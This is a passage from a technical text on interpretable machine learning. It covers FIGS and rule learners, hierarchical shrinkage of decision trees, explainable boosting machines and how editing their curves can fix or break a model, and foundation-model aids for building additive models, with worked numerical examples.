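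Readers may also mistake the separate trees for separate causes. Tan and colleagues caution against this because a sum of trees is not in principle any closer than a single tree to the process that produced the data. They would base trust in a model on its accuracy and its agreement with existing expert knowledge. This matters most in medicine, where they applied a variant called G-FIGS to emergency data on injured children.

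### Averaging many FIGS models

Like CART, FIGS overfits without a cap. Bagging-FIGS reduces overfitting the way a random forest does. It fits 100 FIGS models, each to a different random resample of the cases, limits each split to a random subset of the features, and averages the models' predictions.

Over the benchmark and medical datasets, Bagging-FIGS had an average AUC 0.015 higher than XGBoost and 0.013 higher than a random forest, and did about as well as an additive model. All the methods ran at their default settings, and the margins are small enough that tuning could reverse them. Bagging-FIGS combines a hundred uncapped tree sums, so it is no longer a transparent model. For someone who wants a readable model, it is mainly useful as another reference for measuring how much performance the readable model gives up.

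### Rule learners that work differently

RuleFit builds a similar kind of model less directly. It first grows many trees and turns the paths through them into candidate rules, then fits a linear model with those rules as features. The result is a list of weighted rules. The analyst has to fix the depth of the source trees in advance, whereas FIGS adds a deeper interaction only when doing so reduces the error more than any other candidate split.

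CORELS and the optimal-tree methods address a different weakness, greedy construction. If patients missed an appointment when exactly one of x2 and x3 was true, every first split on the eight patients would have an impurity decrease of zero. CART and FIGS would then have no basis for choosing the right features, while a search over whole trees would find a perfect tree with three splits. But even the best single tree for y = x1 + x2·x3 has five splits.

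Searching for an optimal tree used to be too slow for large datasets. To speed it up, Babbar, Mctavish and colleagues (2025) developed SPLIT, described in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, which searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice does less damage. They report that it is orders of magnitude faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of performance. An analyst can now reasonably fit both a near-optimal tree and a FIGS model and see which kind of error matters more in the data.

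SLIPPER, which William Cohen and Yoram Singer published in 1999, builds a short list of weighted rules by boosting. All the cases start with equal weight, and the weights always add up to 1. In each round SLIPPER looks for a rule, such as "missed an appointment before and wait over 30 days", that covers many "yes" cases and few "no" cases. If p is the total weight of the "yes" cases that the rule covers and q the total weight of the "no" cases, the rule's score is

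```
α = ½ · log((p + ε) / (q + ε))
```

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose p is 0.20 and q is 0.05. Then α is about 0.69. SLIPPER next halves the weight of the covered "yes" cases and doubles the weight of the covered "no" cases, so that both now total 0.10. The rule has nothing more to contribute, and the next round concentrates on cases that the rules so far get wrong or leave out.

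All these rules vote for "yes", and a single default rule with a negative score applies to every patient. If a proposed rule does worse than the default, SLIPPER drops it and adjusts the default score instead. To make a prediction, SLIPPER adds the default score to the scores of the rules that cover the patient and takes the sign of the total. Only those rules affect the prediction, so each decision is quick to check by hand. Like FIGS, SLIPPER aims each addition at what the model has not yet explained, but it cannot extend a rule it has already accepted.

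### Twelve learners on the same data

Kumar and colleagues compared twelve such methods before having a language model write rules. They took eight tables from the suite that Kruschel and colleagues had chosen, turned each into a yes/no task, and fitted every method on up to five training sizes between 100 and 2,000 cases. They drew ten random samples for each combination, for a total of 4,510 runs. They concluded that SLIPPER was the strongest rule learner, followed by CORELS.

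This ranking leaves out the methods that Kumar and colleagues class as ensembles, and FIGS is one of them. Their detailed results, here as the average percentage of test cases that each method got wrong, give a different picture:

| Method | 250 training cases | 1,200 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Boosted stumps | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| SLIPPER | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| CORELS | 24.3 | 23.0 |
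| FIGS | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Greedy rule list | 25.1 | 24.2 |

The comparison with 250 cases covers all eight datasets, and the one with 1,200 covers seven because one dataset has too few cases. FIGS clearly trails SLIPPER with 250 cases. With 1,200, it ties with SLIPPER and is a point ahead of CORELS. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that FIGS gains most on larger samples.

Differences in model size complicate the comparison, because Kumar and colleagues ran the methods at fixed settings that do not impose a common size limit. FIGS could make at most 12 splits. RuleFit could keep 30 rules and also use the original features directly, so its low error is partly due to its longer model. With 2,000 cases, SLIPPER kept about nine rules on average, and each rule can contain several tests. CORELS was given every numerical feature cut into four ranges, which may have reduced its accuracy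 somewhat.

The measure also favours models that rarely predict an uncommon outcome. On the stroke dataset, CORELS had an error of 4.9 per cent in all ten samples at both sizes, the same as a model that predicts nobody will have a stroke. FIGS did predict some strokes, and had an error of 8.3 per cent with 250 cases. Without that dataset, FIGS would be slightly ahead of CORELS at the smaller size too. A hospital would prefer to compare the two by sensitivity and specificity, as in the earlier scan example.

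The boosted stumps are perhaps the most surprising entry, because they had the lowest average error with 1,200 cases even though they consist of 15 one-split trees and cannot represent any interaction. Interactions apparently matter little in these tables, and an additive model may be enough.

Anyone trying these methods needs to check which implementation they are using. The SLIPPER that did well is a rewrite by Kumar and colleagues, who include Cohen, a co-inventor of the method. The separate version in imodels failed in 50 of its 380 runs, including every run on one dataset. FIGS has also been available as an R package, CRAN's *figsr* (2026), since August 2026. *RO-FIGS* extends FIGS by letting a split combine several features instead of testing one, which makes the trees more expressive but each test harder to read.

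## Shrinking the predictions of a fitted tree

CART predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, and an average over few cases is unreliable. Suppose the dental clinic grows a small tree on 100 invented bookings, 20 of which ended in a missed appointment. The first split separates 20 patients who had missed an appointment before, and 40 per cent of them missed again. The next split separates the five of those 20 who waited more than 30 days. Four of them missed, so the tree predicts an 80 per cent chance of a missed appointment for every future patient like them. But even if waiting made no difference and each of the 20 had a 40 per cent chance of missing, at least four of any given five would miss about 9 per cent of the time. CART also compares many possible splits before picking one, so it has many chances to find such a group by luck.

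The usual remedy is pruning, in which the analyst grows a large tree and then removes the splits that improve it too little to justify the extra leaves. Pruning can leave the prediction for the five patients at their own average, 80 per cent, or replace it with the 40 per cent of the group above them, which discards whatever the data show about long waits. The best estimate probably lies somewhere in between.

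Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, proposed keeping a fitted tree's splits and changing only its leaf predictions, pulling each one toward the averages of the nodes above it.

### The formula on one path

Let m₀ be the average outcome at the top of the tree, m₁ the average in the next node down the patient's path, and so on to the leaf, m_L. Let N₀, N₁ and so on be the numbers of training cases in those nodes. An ordinary tree predicts m_L, which is the same as starting at m₀ and adding every step down the path. Hierarchical shrinkage divides each step by a number greater than 1:

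```
prediction = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)/(1 + λ/N₀) + (m₂ − m₁)/(1 + λ/N₁) + …
                + (m_L − m_(L−1))/(1 + λ/N_(L−1))
```

The analyst chooses λ ≥ 0. At zero the tree is unchanged, and as λ grows every prediction moves toward the overall average m₀. Each divisor uses the sample count of the node that the step leaves, so a step out of a node with thousands of cases keeps almost its full size, while one out of a node with 20 cases shrinks a good deal.

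XGBoost uses a simpler version, leaf-based shrinkage, which skips the nodes in between and pulls the leaf straight toward the overall average:

```
prediction = m₀ + (m_L − m₀)/(1 + λ/N_L)
```

The five patients' path has averages 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 and counts 100, 20 and 5. With λ = 10, the two methods give:

```
hierarchical:  0.20 + 0.20/(1 + 10/100) + 0.40/(1 + 10/20) = 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.65
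leaf-based:    0.20 + 0.60/(1 + 10/5)                      = 0.20 + 0.20        = 0.40
```

The hierarchical prediction is also a weighted average of the three nodes, with weight 0.67 on the leaf, 0.24 on the middle node and 0.09 on the top. Other values of λ give:

| λ | Hierarchical | Leaf-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

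A given λ shrinks more in the leaf-based formula, so a fair comparison requires tuning λ separately for each method. Leaf-based shrinkage would also predict 0.65 for these patients if λ were about 1.7. More importantly, leaf-based shrinkage treats all leaves with the same count and average alike. If the middle node had an average of 0.60 instead of 0.40, the hierarchical prediction at λ = 10 would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, because the leaf's neighbours would then have a higher average risk. The leaf-based prediction would stay at 0.40.

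The hierarchical formula also preserves the average prediction, because the two groups produced by a split share one divisor and their adjustments cancel out. Over all 100 patients the average stays at 20 per cent, whereas leaf-based shrinkage lowers it to 18 per cent. This matters to a clinic that uses the predictions as probabilities, for instance to estimate how many chairs will be empty next week.

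### Why one λ can serve every split

Hierarchical shrinkage is the same calculation as a ridge regression on the tree's splits. Ridge regression fits a linear formula by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights toward zero. Each split becomes one feature. If the split sends N_L cases left and N_R right, the feature is √(N_R/N_L) for cases on the left, −√(N_L/N_R) for cases on the right, and 0 for cases that never reach the split. For the split of 20 patients into 5 and 15, the values are 1.73 and −0.58.

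The squares of these values add up to the number of cases in the node (5 × 3 + 15 × ⅓ = 20). The features are also orthogonal, meaning the products of any two of them add up to zero over the training cases, so the regression can fit each weight separately. If S is the sum of feature times outcome, ordinary regression gives the weight S/N. Ridge regression gives S/(N + λ), which is S/N divided by 1 + λ/N, the divisor in the shrinkage formula. Jason Klusowski showed in 2021 that ordinary regression on these features reproduces the unshrunk tree, and Agarwal and colleagues extended his proof to ridge regression.

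This equivalence is exact for any tree, but it does not imply that one value of λ suits every split. Agarwal and colleagues support using a single λ with a rougher argument. The ideal λ for a single split is the noise in the node divided by the square of the split's true weight, which depends mainly on the true difference between its two sides. They expect the noise to be similar across nodes if the tree stopped growing when splits no longer reduced impurity enough. The squared difference between the two sides shrinks roughly as 2^(−2·depth/p), where p is the number of features, so with ten features the ideal λ only doubles over five levels of the tree.

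The argument is weaker for tables with few columns. With three features, the ideal λ rises about tenfold over the same five levels. The argument also assumes that all features matter about equally and that splits divide their nodes fairly evenly.

Leaf-based shrinkage is also a ridge regression, but its features are yes/no indicators, one for each leaf. The true weight of each indicator is the leaf's expected outcome, so the ideal λ can differ greatly from leaf to leaf, and a single value is a worse compromise.

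The case for a single λ also assumes what statisticians call honesty, meaning that the tree's structure is independent of the outcomes used to compute its averages. Analysts can ensure this by choosing the splits on one part of the data and computing the averages from another, but few do, because each part is then smaller. In the clinic's tree, the same five patients were used to choose the split and compute its average, so the gap probably looks wider than it is and needs more shrinkage than the theory suggests. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use experiments to show that the reasoning still roughly holds.

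### Gains for single trees

The experiments used sixteen datasets. Eight have yes/no outcomes and between 270 and 6,172 cases, and eight have numerical outcomes and between 200 and 20,640 cases. The team trained on two-thirds of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random divisions. They grew trees with ten different numbers of leaves from 2 to 32 and measured each tree before and after shrinkage. At 15 leaves, the average relative gains were:

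| Tree | AUC, yes/no outcomes | R², numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| CART with pruning | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| C4.5 | 8% | not tested |

These gains are percentages of the original score, so an AUC of 0.70 that improves by 6.2 per cent becomes about 0.74. This is a useful gain for a change that adds no splits. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so shrinkage can improve it only by changing the order of the leaves. For example, a leaf that falls from 0.80 to 0.65 drops below a larger one that stays near 0.70. Shrinkage also improves pruned trees, so it corrects something that pruning doesn't.

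Gains were largest on small datasets and grew with the number of leaves. On the larger datasets, gains were substantial only for trees with many more leaves, which overfitted badly without shrinkage. This follows from the formula. At λ = 10, a step out of a node with 2,000 cases shrinks by only 0.5 per cent, so a five-leaf tree fitted to tens of thousands of patients will hardly change.

GOSDT, the optimal-tree method, also gained little. Its trees were often very shallow, and the team had to cut each dataset to its five most important features and stop the search after an hour. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether larger optimal trees would benefit.

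Hierarchical shrinkage also tended to beat leaf-based shrinkage on both kinds of outcome. In a simulation, the outcome was a sum of ten features plus noise, with 40 irrelevant features and 500 training cases. As the team added leaves, CART's error fell and then rose, while the error of the shrunk trees kept falling because shrinkage reduced how much their predictions varied between samples.

### Random forests and the stability of their explanations

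A random forest normally grows its trees until each leaf is pure, then averages their predictions to cancel the noise. Agarwal and colleagues applied shrinkage to every tree in the forest and found higher accuracy across their datasets. Shrunk forests often matched ordinary ones five times their size. They also beat forests tuned by limiting depth or the number of features each split may consider. The published paper reports this for all the datasets, but the preprint reported it for all except the breast-cancer data.

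Shrinkage helped other sums of trees less. It slightly improved gradient boosting on small datasets and made no real difference on larger ones. It also barely changed BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which averages many possible sums of small trees and already includes leaf-based shrinkage.

Analysts usually explain forests with a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. To test how stable these explanations are, the team set aside 50 breast-cancer cases and fitted 100 forests, each to a random two-thirds of the remaining cases. Shrinkage made the SHAP values for the 50 cases vary much less from forest to forest. It had the same effect on datasets where it barely improved accuracy, such as heart disease and ionosphere.

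Some of this stability may come from the contributions being smaller. In the breast-cancer plots, the features' contributions run from roughly −0.15 to 0.20 before shrinkage and from −0.02 to 0.06 after it. Smaller numbers vary less, and a forest with an enormous λ would have stable SHAP values because they would all be close to zero. The team did not adjust the variance for the size of the contributions. They also found that the SHAP values for each feature formed tighter clusters after shrinkage, which is more informative because it suggests that the forest had dropped some unnecessary interactions and moved closer to an additive model.

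Shrinkage also smoothed the boundaries between predicted "yes" and "no" regions. In forests fitted to only two features, it raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.787 on the diabetes data but lowered it slightly, from 0.774 to 0.768, on the heart data.

### An independent check

Mohorčič and Ocepek (2023), in *[Re] Hierarchical Shrinkage*, rewrote the experiments and added some of their own, using the original team's implementation in imodels. They reproduced most of the results. Shrinkage improved accuracy "most of the time, but not always", which is weaker than the original claim that it never hurt. It beat the other ways of limiting overfitting on single trees but not on random forests. The original team did not specify how they tuned the rival forest methods, and their experiment code did not run as supplied, so the disagreement over forests may come from tuning.

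There appears to have been no comparable re-test between 2024 and 2026, so the evidence is strongest for small single trees on modestly sized datasets. This is also where people who want transparent models would most want to use the method.

### Choosing λ and the number of leaves

Cross-validation is the standard way to choose λ. Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100. This takes little computation because λ affects only the leaf values, so the analyst grows the tree once for each training part and then tries every λ on it. By contrast, testing several depths for a forest means growing it again for each depth. Because of the connection to ridge regression, the analyst can instead use generalized cross-validation, which needs only one fit in total. But it treats the splits as if they had been fixed in advance, so it may choose too small a λ when the splits were chosen using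 the same outcomes.

Software varies in how much of this it automates. For example, Wright's *hshrink* in the R package ranger modifies a fitted forest directly but leaves the choice of λ to the user.

Tuning λ and the number of leaves together can make the tree harder to read. Shrinkage removes much of the penalty for extra leaves, so cross-validation may select a larger tree than it would without shrinkage. Agarwal and colleagues see this as an advantage because a larger tree may reveal subgroups that a smaller one misses. A clinic that needs a tree its receptionists can follow should fix the number of leaves and tune only λ.

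Shrinkage also changes what the printed numbers mean. In the example, 0.65 is no longer the share of the leaf's patients who missed an appointment, which was four out of five. Printing the raw count beside the shrunk prediction lets a reader see both the observed share and how much shrinkage changed it.

### What shrinkage cannot repair

Shrinkage does not change the tree's splits. If CART splits on the wrong feature, shrinkage reduces the effect on predictions, but the misleading test remains in the tree. Shrinkage also does not add features that CART overlooked because they matter only in combination, or remove the repeated splits that a single tree needs to represent a sum.

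Shrinkage may still make those repeats less harmful. The proof that single trees learn additive patterns slowly applies to trees that predict the plain average in each leaf. Agarwal and colleagues argue that shrinkage avoids this limit by pooling information from several leaves, but they do not prove a faster rate. They also suggest applying shrinkage to sums of trees such as FIGS.

*STAND* (2024), a method for interactively teaching a program a task, applies this shrinkage while the tree is still growing. Before it scores a possible split deep in the tree, it shrinks the class probabilities in the impurity formula toward those of the nodes above. A pattern in a handful of cases then has less influence on the choice of split.

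### Bayesian relatives

Trevor Hastie and Daryl Pregibon described an earlier form of the idea, a recursive way of shrinking trees, in 1990, and Hugh Chipman and Robert McCulloch built a similar hierarchy into a Bayesian version of CART in 2000. Agarwal and colleagues came across both papers only while their own was under review.

*Bayesian post-hoc regularization of random forests* (2023) also adjusts trees after training. It relies on the steadier patterns near the top of each tree. Deeper nodes are more specific and may reflect noise, so the method can reduce their influence, which is a form of pruning.

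More recent Bayesian work lets the amount of shrinkage differ within a tree. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) gives every leaf value its own shrinkage parameter and adds one for the whole tree. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) argues that when a model sets each leaf's variance independently, larger trees can produce more and more substantial effects. It therefore divides a total variance for the tree among the leaves, following the tree's branches. Both methods address the same problem of small leaves, but they estimate treatment effects with sums of many trees, so a person cannot read the whole model.

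## Fitting and correcting additive models

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) can contain even more trees than the Bayesian models just described, often tens of thousands, but each tree in its main part tests only one feature. All the trees for a feature therefore add up to a single curve. The finished model has the additive form from the dental clinic example, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

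```
g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … (a few chosen pairs)
```

For yes/no outcomes, g converts a probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the contributions add up on that scale. Software can plot each f as a graph and each pair term as a coloured grid.

### Boosting one feature at a time

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, set out the fitting procedure step by step:

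1. The model starts as a single number, the log-odds of a "yes" in the training data. If 20 per cent of the clinic's patients miss their appointments, this is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.
2. The procedure calculates the residuals and fits a very small tree to them, using only the first feature. By default, a tree has at most three leaves.
3. It multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate of 0.01 and adds the result to the model.
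4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same with the second feature, then the third, until it has used every feature once. This is one round.
5. It runs up to 5,000 rounds, but stops if accuracy on held-out data has not improved for 50 rounds.
6. It adds up each feature's trees to get the shape function, which is a series of steps that the software stores as a lookup table.

Ordinary boosting would use whichever feature reduces the error most at each step. Taking the features in turn matters when they overlap. Suppose the clinic's table records the wait in both days and hours, so a tree on either column could fit the whole pattern. With a learning rate of 0.01, the tree on the first column fits 1 per cent of the pattern, and the tree on the second fits 1 per cent of the remaining 99 per cent. After many rounds the two curves are nearly equal. With a learning rate of 1, the first column's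 curve would contain the whole pattern and the second's would be flat.

Single fits are unstable, so the EBM also uses bagging, which repeats the procedure on random samples of the cases and averages the resulting curves. Nori and colleagues recommended 100 repeats for the best results, with each tree also averaged over 100 resamples, but set the package's defaults much lower for speed. The spread of the curves across repeats roughly indicates how far to trust each part of the average curve.

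### Choosing pairs and purifying them

With 200 features there are 19,900 possible pairs, too many for anyone to read a grid for each. The standard selection method, FAST, fits a small two-feature tree for each pair to the residuals left by the single-feature curves, then ranks the pairs by how much error the tree removes. The analyst decides how many to keep, and boosting then fits those pairs in rotation too.

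For the eight patients in the FIGS example, the outcome was y = x1 + x2·x3, where x1 is an earlier missed appointment, x2 a long wait and x3 an age under 30. The best single-feature curves leave a residual of +0.25 for patients with both or neither of x2 and x3, and −0.25 for patients with exactly one. A tree on x2 and x3 removes all of this error, and a tree on either other pair of features removes none.

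A model with pair terms can make the same predictions in many different ways, because an effect of x2 can sit in the curve for x2 or in the grid for x2 and x3. Here are two versions of the model for the eight patients:

| Term | Version A | Version B (purified) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Earlier missed appointment | yes +0.5, no −0.5 | yes +0.5, no −0.5 |
| Long wait | no effect | yes +0.25, no −0.25 |
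| Under 30 | no effect | yes +0.25, no −0.25 |
| Long wait and under 30 | both +1, otherwise 0 | both or neither +0.25, exactly one −0.25 |

Both versions predict 2 missed appointments for a patient with all three characteristics and 0 for a patient with none. A reader of version A could conclude that waiting has no effect of its own, although patients with long waits miss 0.5 more appointments on average. Purification prevents this by moving whatever a single feature can account for from the grid into that feature's curve. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, call purification crucial because the curves otherwise have no fixed meaning. For the same reason, the EBM centres each curve by subtracting its average over the training cases, and adds that average to the starting value.

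### One prediction by hand

Hsiao and colleagues give an invented example with two features. For a case with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5, a reader looks up three values:

```
starting value         0.00
f₁(5)                 −0.36
f₂(0.5)               +0.13
f₁₂(5, 0.5)           +0.25
total                 +0.02   ->   1/(1 + e^(−0.02)) = 50.5%
```

The prediction is a very narrow "yes". Hsiao and colleagues print the total as −0.02 and conclude "no", but the sign is wrong. Without the pair term, the total would be −0.23 and the probability 44 per cent, so the term changes the prediction from "no" to "yes".

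The contributions are on the log-odds scale, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts for different patients. Here, a contribution of 0.25 raises the probability by about six percentage points. For a patient whose other terms total −4, it would raise the probability only from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent.

### The asthma term

The best-known argument for additive models in medicine comes from a model of pneumonia deaths that Rich Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, published with colleagues in 2015. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. This pattern was in the data, but only because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent away the patients who most needed that treatment.

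An additive model has a separate term for asthma, so a doctor can see the mistake and an analyst can remove the term or reverse its sign. A neural network fitted to the same records could have the same fault without anyone noticing. Measuring accuracy on test patients would not reveal the problem, because they had received the same extra care.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes another fault in a model of pneumonia deaths. The curve for heart rate was flat between 38 and 125 beats a minute and added 0.22 to the log-odds of death, although this range includes normal heart rates. The data contained no patients in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91 per cent of patients, probably because staff recorded only abnormal values, and these patients were entered as 0. The curve between 38 and 125 only connected the values for very slow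 and very fast heart rates. Chen and colleagues lowered this part of the curve to its value at 0, without refitting the model. They report that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

This edit cannot affect accuracy on the original data, since no patient there falls in the edited range. It matters only when the model is used for a patient whose recorded heart rate is normal.

### Artefacts that editing cannot repair

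Some faults that are visible in a curve cannot be fixed by editing the curve. In MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, the P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and low values are dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that the predicted risk fell sharply at a ratio of about 323 and rose again just after it. Doctors had not measured the ratio in 60 per cent of patients, mostly those who seemed to breathe well, and the missing values had been filled with the average of the measured ones, 323.6. Healthy patients with no measurement and sick patients with a true ratio near 323 therefore share one point on the curve, and no single risk value is right for both. The remedy is to give missing values their own code in the data, such as −1.

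Two more sophisticated methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements, also assigned low ratios to many healthy patients. This lowered the predicted risk for everyone with a ratio between 0 and about 800, and the error was harder to notice because it produced no sharp dip.

Giving missing values a separate code also allows a simple test of whether they are missing purely by chance. If they are, the patients without a value are a random sample, and the centred curve should be close to zero at that code. On partly simulated data, this test detected about 90 per cent of cases where values were not missing purely by chance. Little's test, the older standard, detected all of them but raised more false alarms when at least 20 per cent of the values were missing.

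### What an edit can break

Hsiao and colleagues measured the effect of a much larger edit. Their model predicts lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways during an earthquake, from five features of 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the model's curve for groundwater depth lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and only two of them had spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that soil type, which the data do not include, kept the others from spreading.

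They replaced the curves for groundwater and strength of shaking with smooth ones that only rise or only fall, fitted to the parts of the originals they trusted. They replaced the curve for distance to the river with a single step. In three pair grids, they overwrote the cells that departed most from physical expectation. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mainly by adding false alarms.

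Hsiao and colleagues describe this as an acceptable trade-off of 4 to 5 per cent, although the fall in AUC was larger. The test is somewhat unfair to the edited model, because the test sites come from the same earthquake and have the same gap in their data. But it gives no evidence that the edited model is better anywhere else, and only sites from another earthquake could settle that. The asthma edit has the same problem, because an analyst who corrects a pattern on the grounds that the data are misleading cannot use those data to check the correction.

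Correlated features make editing riskier. In the clinic's table with two columns for the wait, setting the curve for days to zero removes only half the effect, because the other half is in the curve for hours. If a hospital deletes the asthma term, a column for inhaler prescriptions may still wrongly lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model is worse, because the model can then assign the whole effect to the inhaler column. Before editing a term, an analyst should look for other features that could produce the same effect, and afterwards check the model's total predictions for the affected patients instead of the one curve.

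Van Ness and colleagues give height, weight and body mass index as a typical case in which a model divides an effect among related features. Their data had 1,590 features for 363,398 patients, and they automatically dropped redundant features before fitting an EBM. This makes the remaining curves easier to interpret, but a reader may assume that the feature kept from a redundant group is the only one that matters.

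### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted nine kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) to ten datasets. The four best had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves often differed. On the COMPAS data from Broward County, a model with smooth curves showed a strong effect of race on rearrest. A variant of the EBM that always uses the most helpful feature next, instead of rotating through the features, showed almost none. The smooth model also showed risk rising steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, while another method showed no effect.

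The variant without rotation had probably moved the effect of race into features correlated with it. Its overall loss, a measure of prediction error, was only 0.5 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's, but its loss for Asian defendants was 6.5 per cent higher. The second figure is very uncertain because the group had only 31 people. On a dataset of incomes, the variant's loss was 5 per cent higher overall and 19 per cent higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model which uses few features can hide bias and do worse on small groups. This is a risk of choosing short models for their readability.

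To test which curves to believe, Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones from a known additive model and checked how well each method recovered the true curves. The methods generally did best on data simulated from a model of their own kind. Two other methods beat the EBM when each was judged by its worst result across five kinds of simulated data. The team still recommends tree-based additive models, including the EBM, because they also did well on accuracy, use of all the features and detection of odd patterns in the data. Caruana is a co-author, so independent confirmation would be useful.

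The curves also may not show causal effects. In the intensive-care data, the EBM's predicted risk dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, which lowers their risk. If so, the curve shows the combined effect of blood pressure and treatment, and it does not show that raising a patient's pressure from 174 to 176 would help them. However, in the simulated data the tree-based methods also produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175 when the true curve was smooth. Some of the dips may therefore come from the method, and fitting a second kind of additive model is an easy way to check before looking for a medical reason.

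### Curves from a foundation model

Tabular foundation models, the pre-trained networks that led the earlier accuracy comparisons, can also help build additive models. In *GAMformer*, Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 50.8 million parameters on synthetic tables to fit them. Given a labelled table, the network divides each feature's range into 64 bins and outputs one contribution per bin, producing all the curves in a single pass without boosting rounds or settings to tune. To make a prediction, a reader looks up one bin per feature and adds the contributions, as with an EBM. The finished model is transparent because the network plays no part in prediction.

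On classification tables of up to 2,000 cases, GAMformer ranked slightly ahead of an EBM without pair terms, and the two performed about equally well when both had pairs. GAMformer still relies on FAST to choose the pairs. It did worse than the EBM on a regression task, predicting Californian house prices, with a typical error of about $68,000 against $58,000. Mueller and colleagues describe this gap as slight. The network also has trouble making use of tables more than twice as large as those it was trained on.

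GAMformer tends to produce smoother curves than the EBM, probably because of the synthetic tables used to train it, though it did reproduce the sharp dip in the P/F ratio. Its biases come from training data that the analyst never sees, so comparing its curves with those of a second method is at least as important here.

Other researchers have changed the foundation models or networks themselves. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026) designed a network for tabular data that keeps the effect of each feature identifiable. They report that it can match opaque models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) discusses a different kind of transparency, in which users can see which training cases a prediction depends on.

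### Interactions from a foundation model

FAST considers only pairs, and it judges them by what the single-feature curves leave unexplained. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model to suggest the interactions instead. Its method, TabDistill, first gives the training table to TabPFN-2, an earlier version of the model from Prior Labs. For each training case, a post-hoc method called SPEX hides different combinations of features, up to 500 times, and records how the prediction changes. It then finds a short formula that reproduces these changes and lists the groups of two or three features in it. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across all cases and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM.

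The EBM is trained on the real outcomes, not on TabPFN's predictions, so it isn't a surrogate. TabPFN only determines which interaction terms the EBM can include. A useless interaction gives people an extra term to read and may fit some noise, but a person can inspect and delete that term.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were variants of TabDistill, and averaged the ranks over the datasets:

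| Measure and number of interactions | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, regression, 1 interaction | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| Average error, regression, 8 interactions | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| AUC, classification, 1 interaction | 2.80 | 4.05 | 4.91 |
| AUC, classification, 6 interactions | 4.00 | 3.66 | 4.16 |

A lower rank is better. TabDistill had the clearest advantage when the model could have only one or two interactions, which is when choosing them well matters most and the model is easiest to read. FAST ranked ahead on AUC with five and six interactions, although Jia and colleagues describe TabDistill's improvements as consistent. The ranks also do not measure how much accuracy an analyst would gain, which may be very little. On one collection of regression datasets, TabPFN itself still ranked well ahead of the EBM with TabDistill's interactions.

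The comparison counts a group of three features as one interaction, the same as a pair, although a group of three is harder to read. In data on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill picked out longitude, latitude and model type together, because sport and non-sport versions had different price patterns across the map. A pair fits on one grid, but this term needs a separate map for each model type. With three continuous features, the reader would have to look at a series of slices.

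## Turning language-model embeddings into word weights and keyword trees

An additive model can take text as input by treating each word as a feature with its own weight, but it then ignores how words combine. In film reviews, "good" usually counts in a film's favour, but "not good" counts against it. The usual remedy is to add n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, so that pairs (bigrams) and triples (trigrams) get their own weights. This is a bag-of-n-grams model, a "bag" because it ignores where each phrase occurs in the text.

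### Why counting phrases runs out of data

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² different trigrams. Any real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of these, but still too many to learn a reliable weight for each. Singh and colleagues counted the n-grams in Rotten Tomatoes, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews. Its 8,530 training sentences contain 16,631 different words, 93,921 bigrams and 147,426 trigrams, and 93 per cent of the trigrams occur only once. A model with a separate weight for each trigram would have about 17 weights per training sentence, most of them based on a single example.

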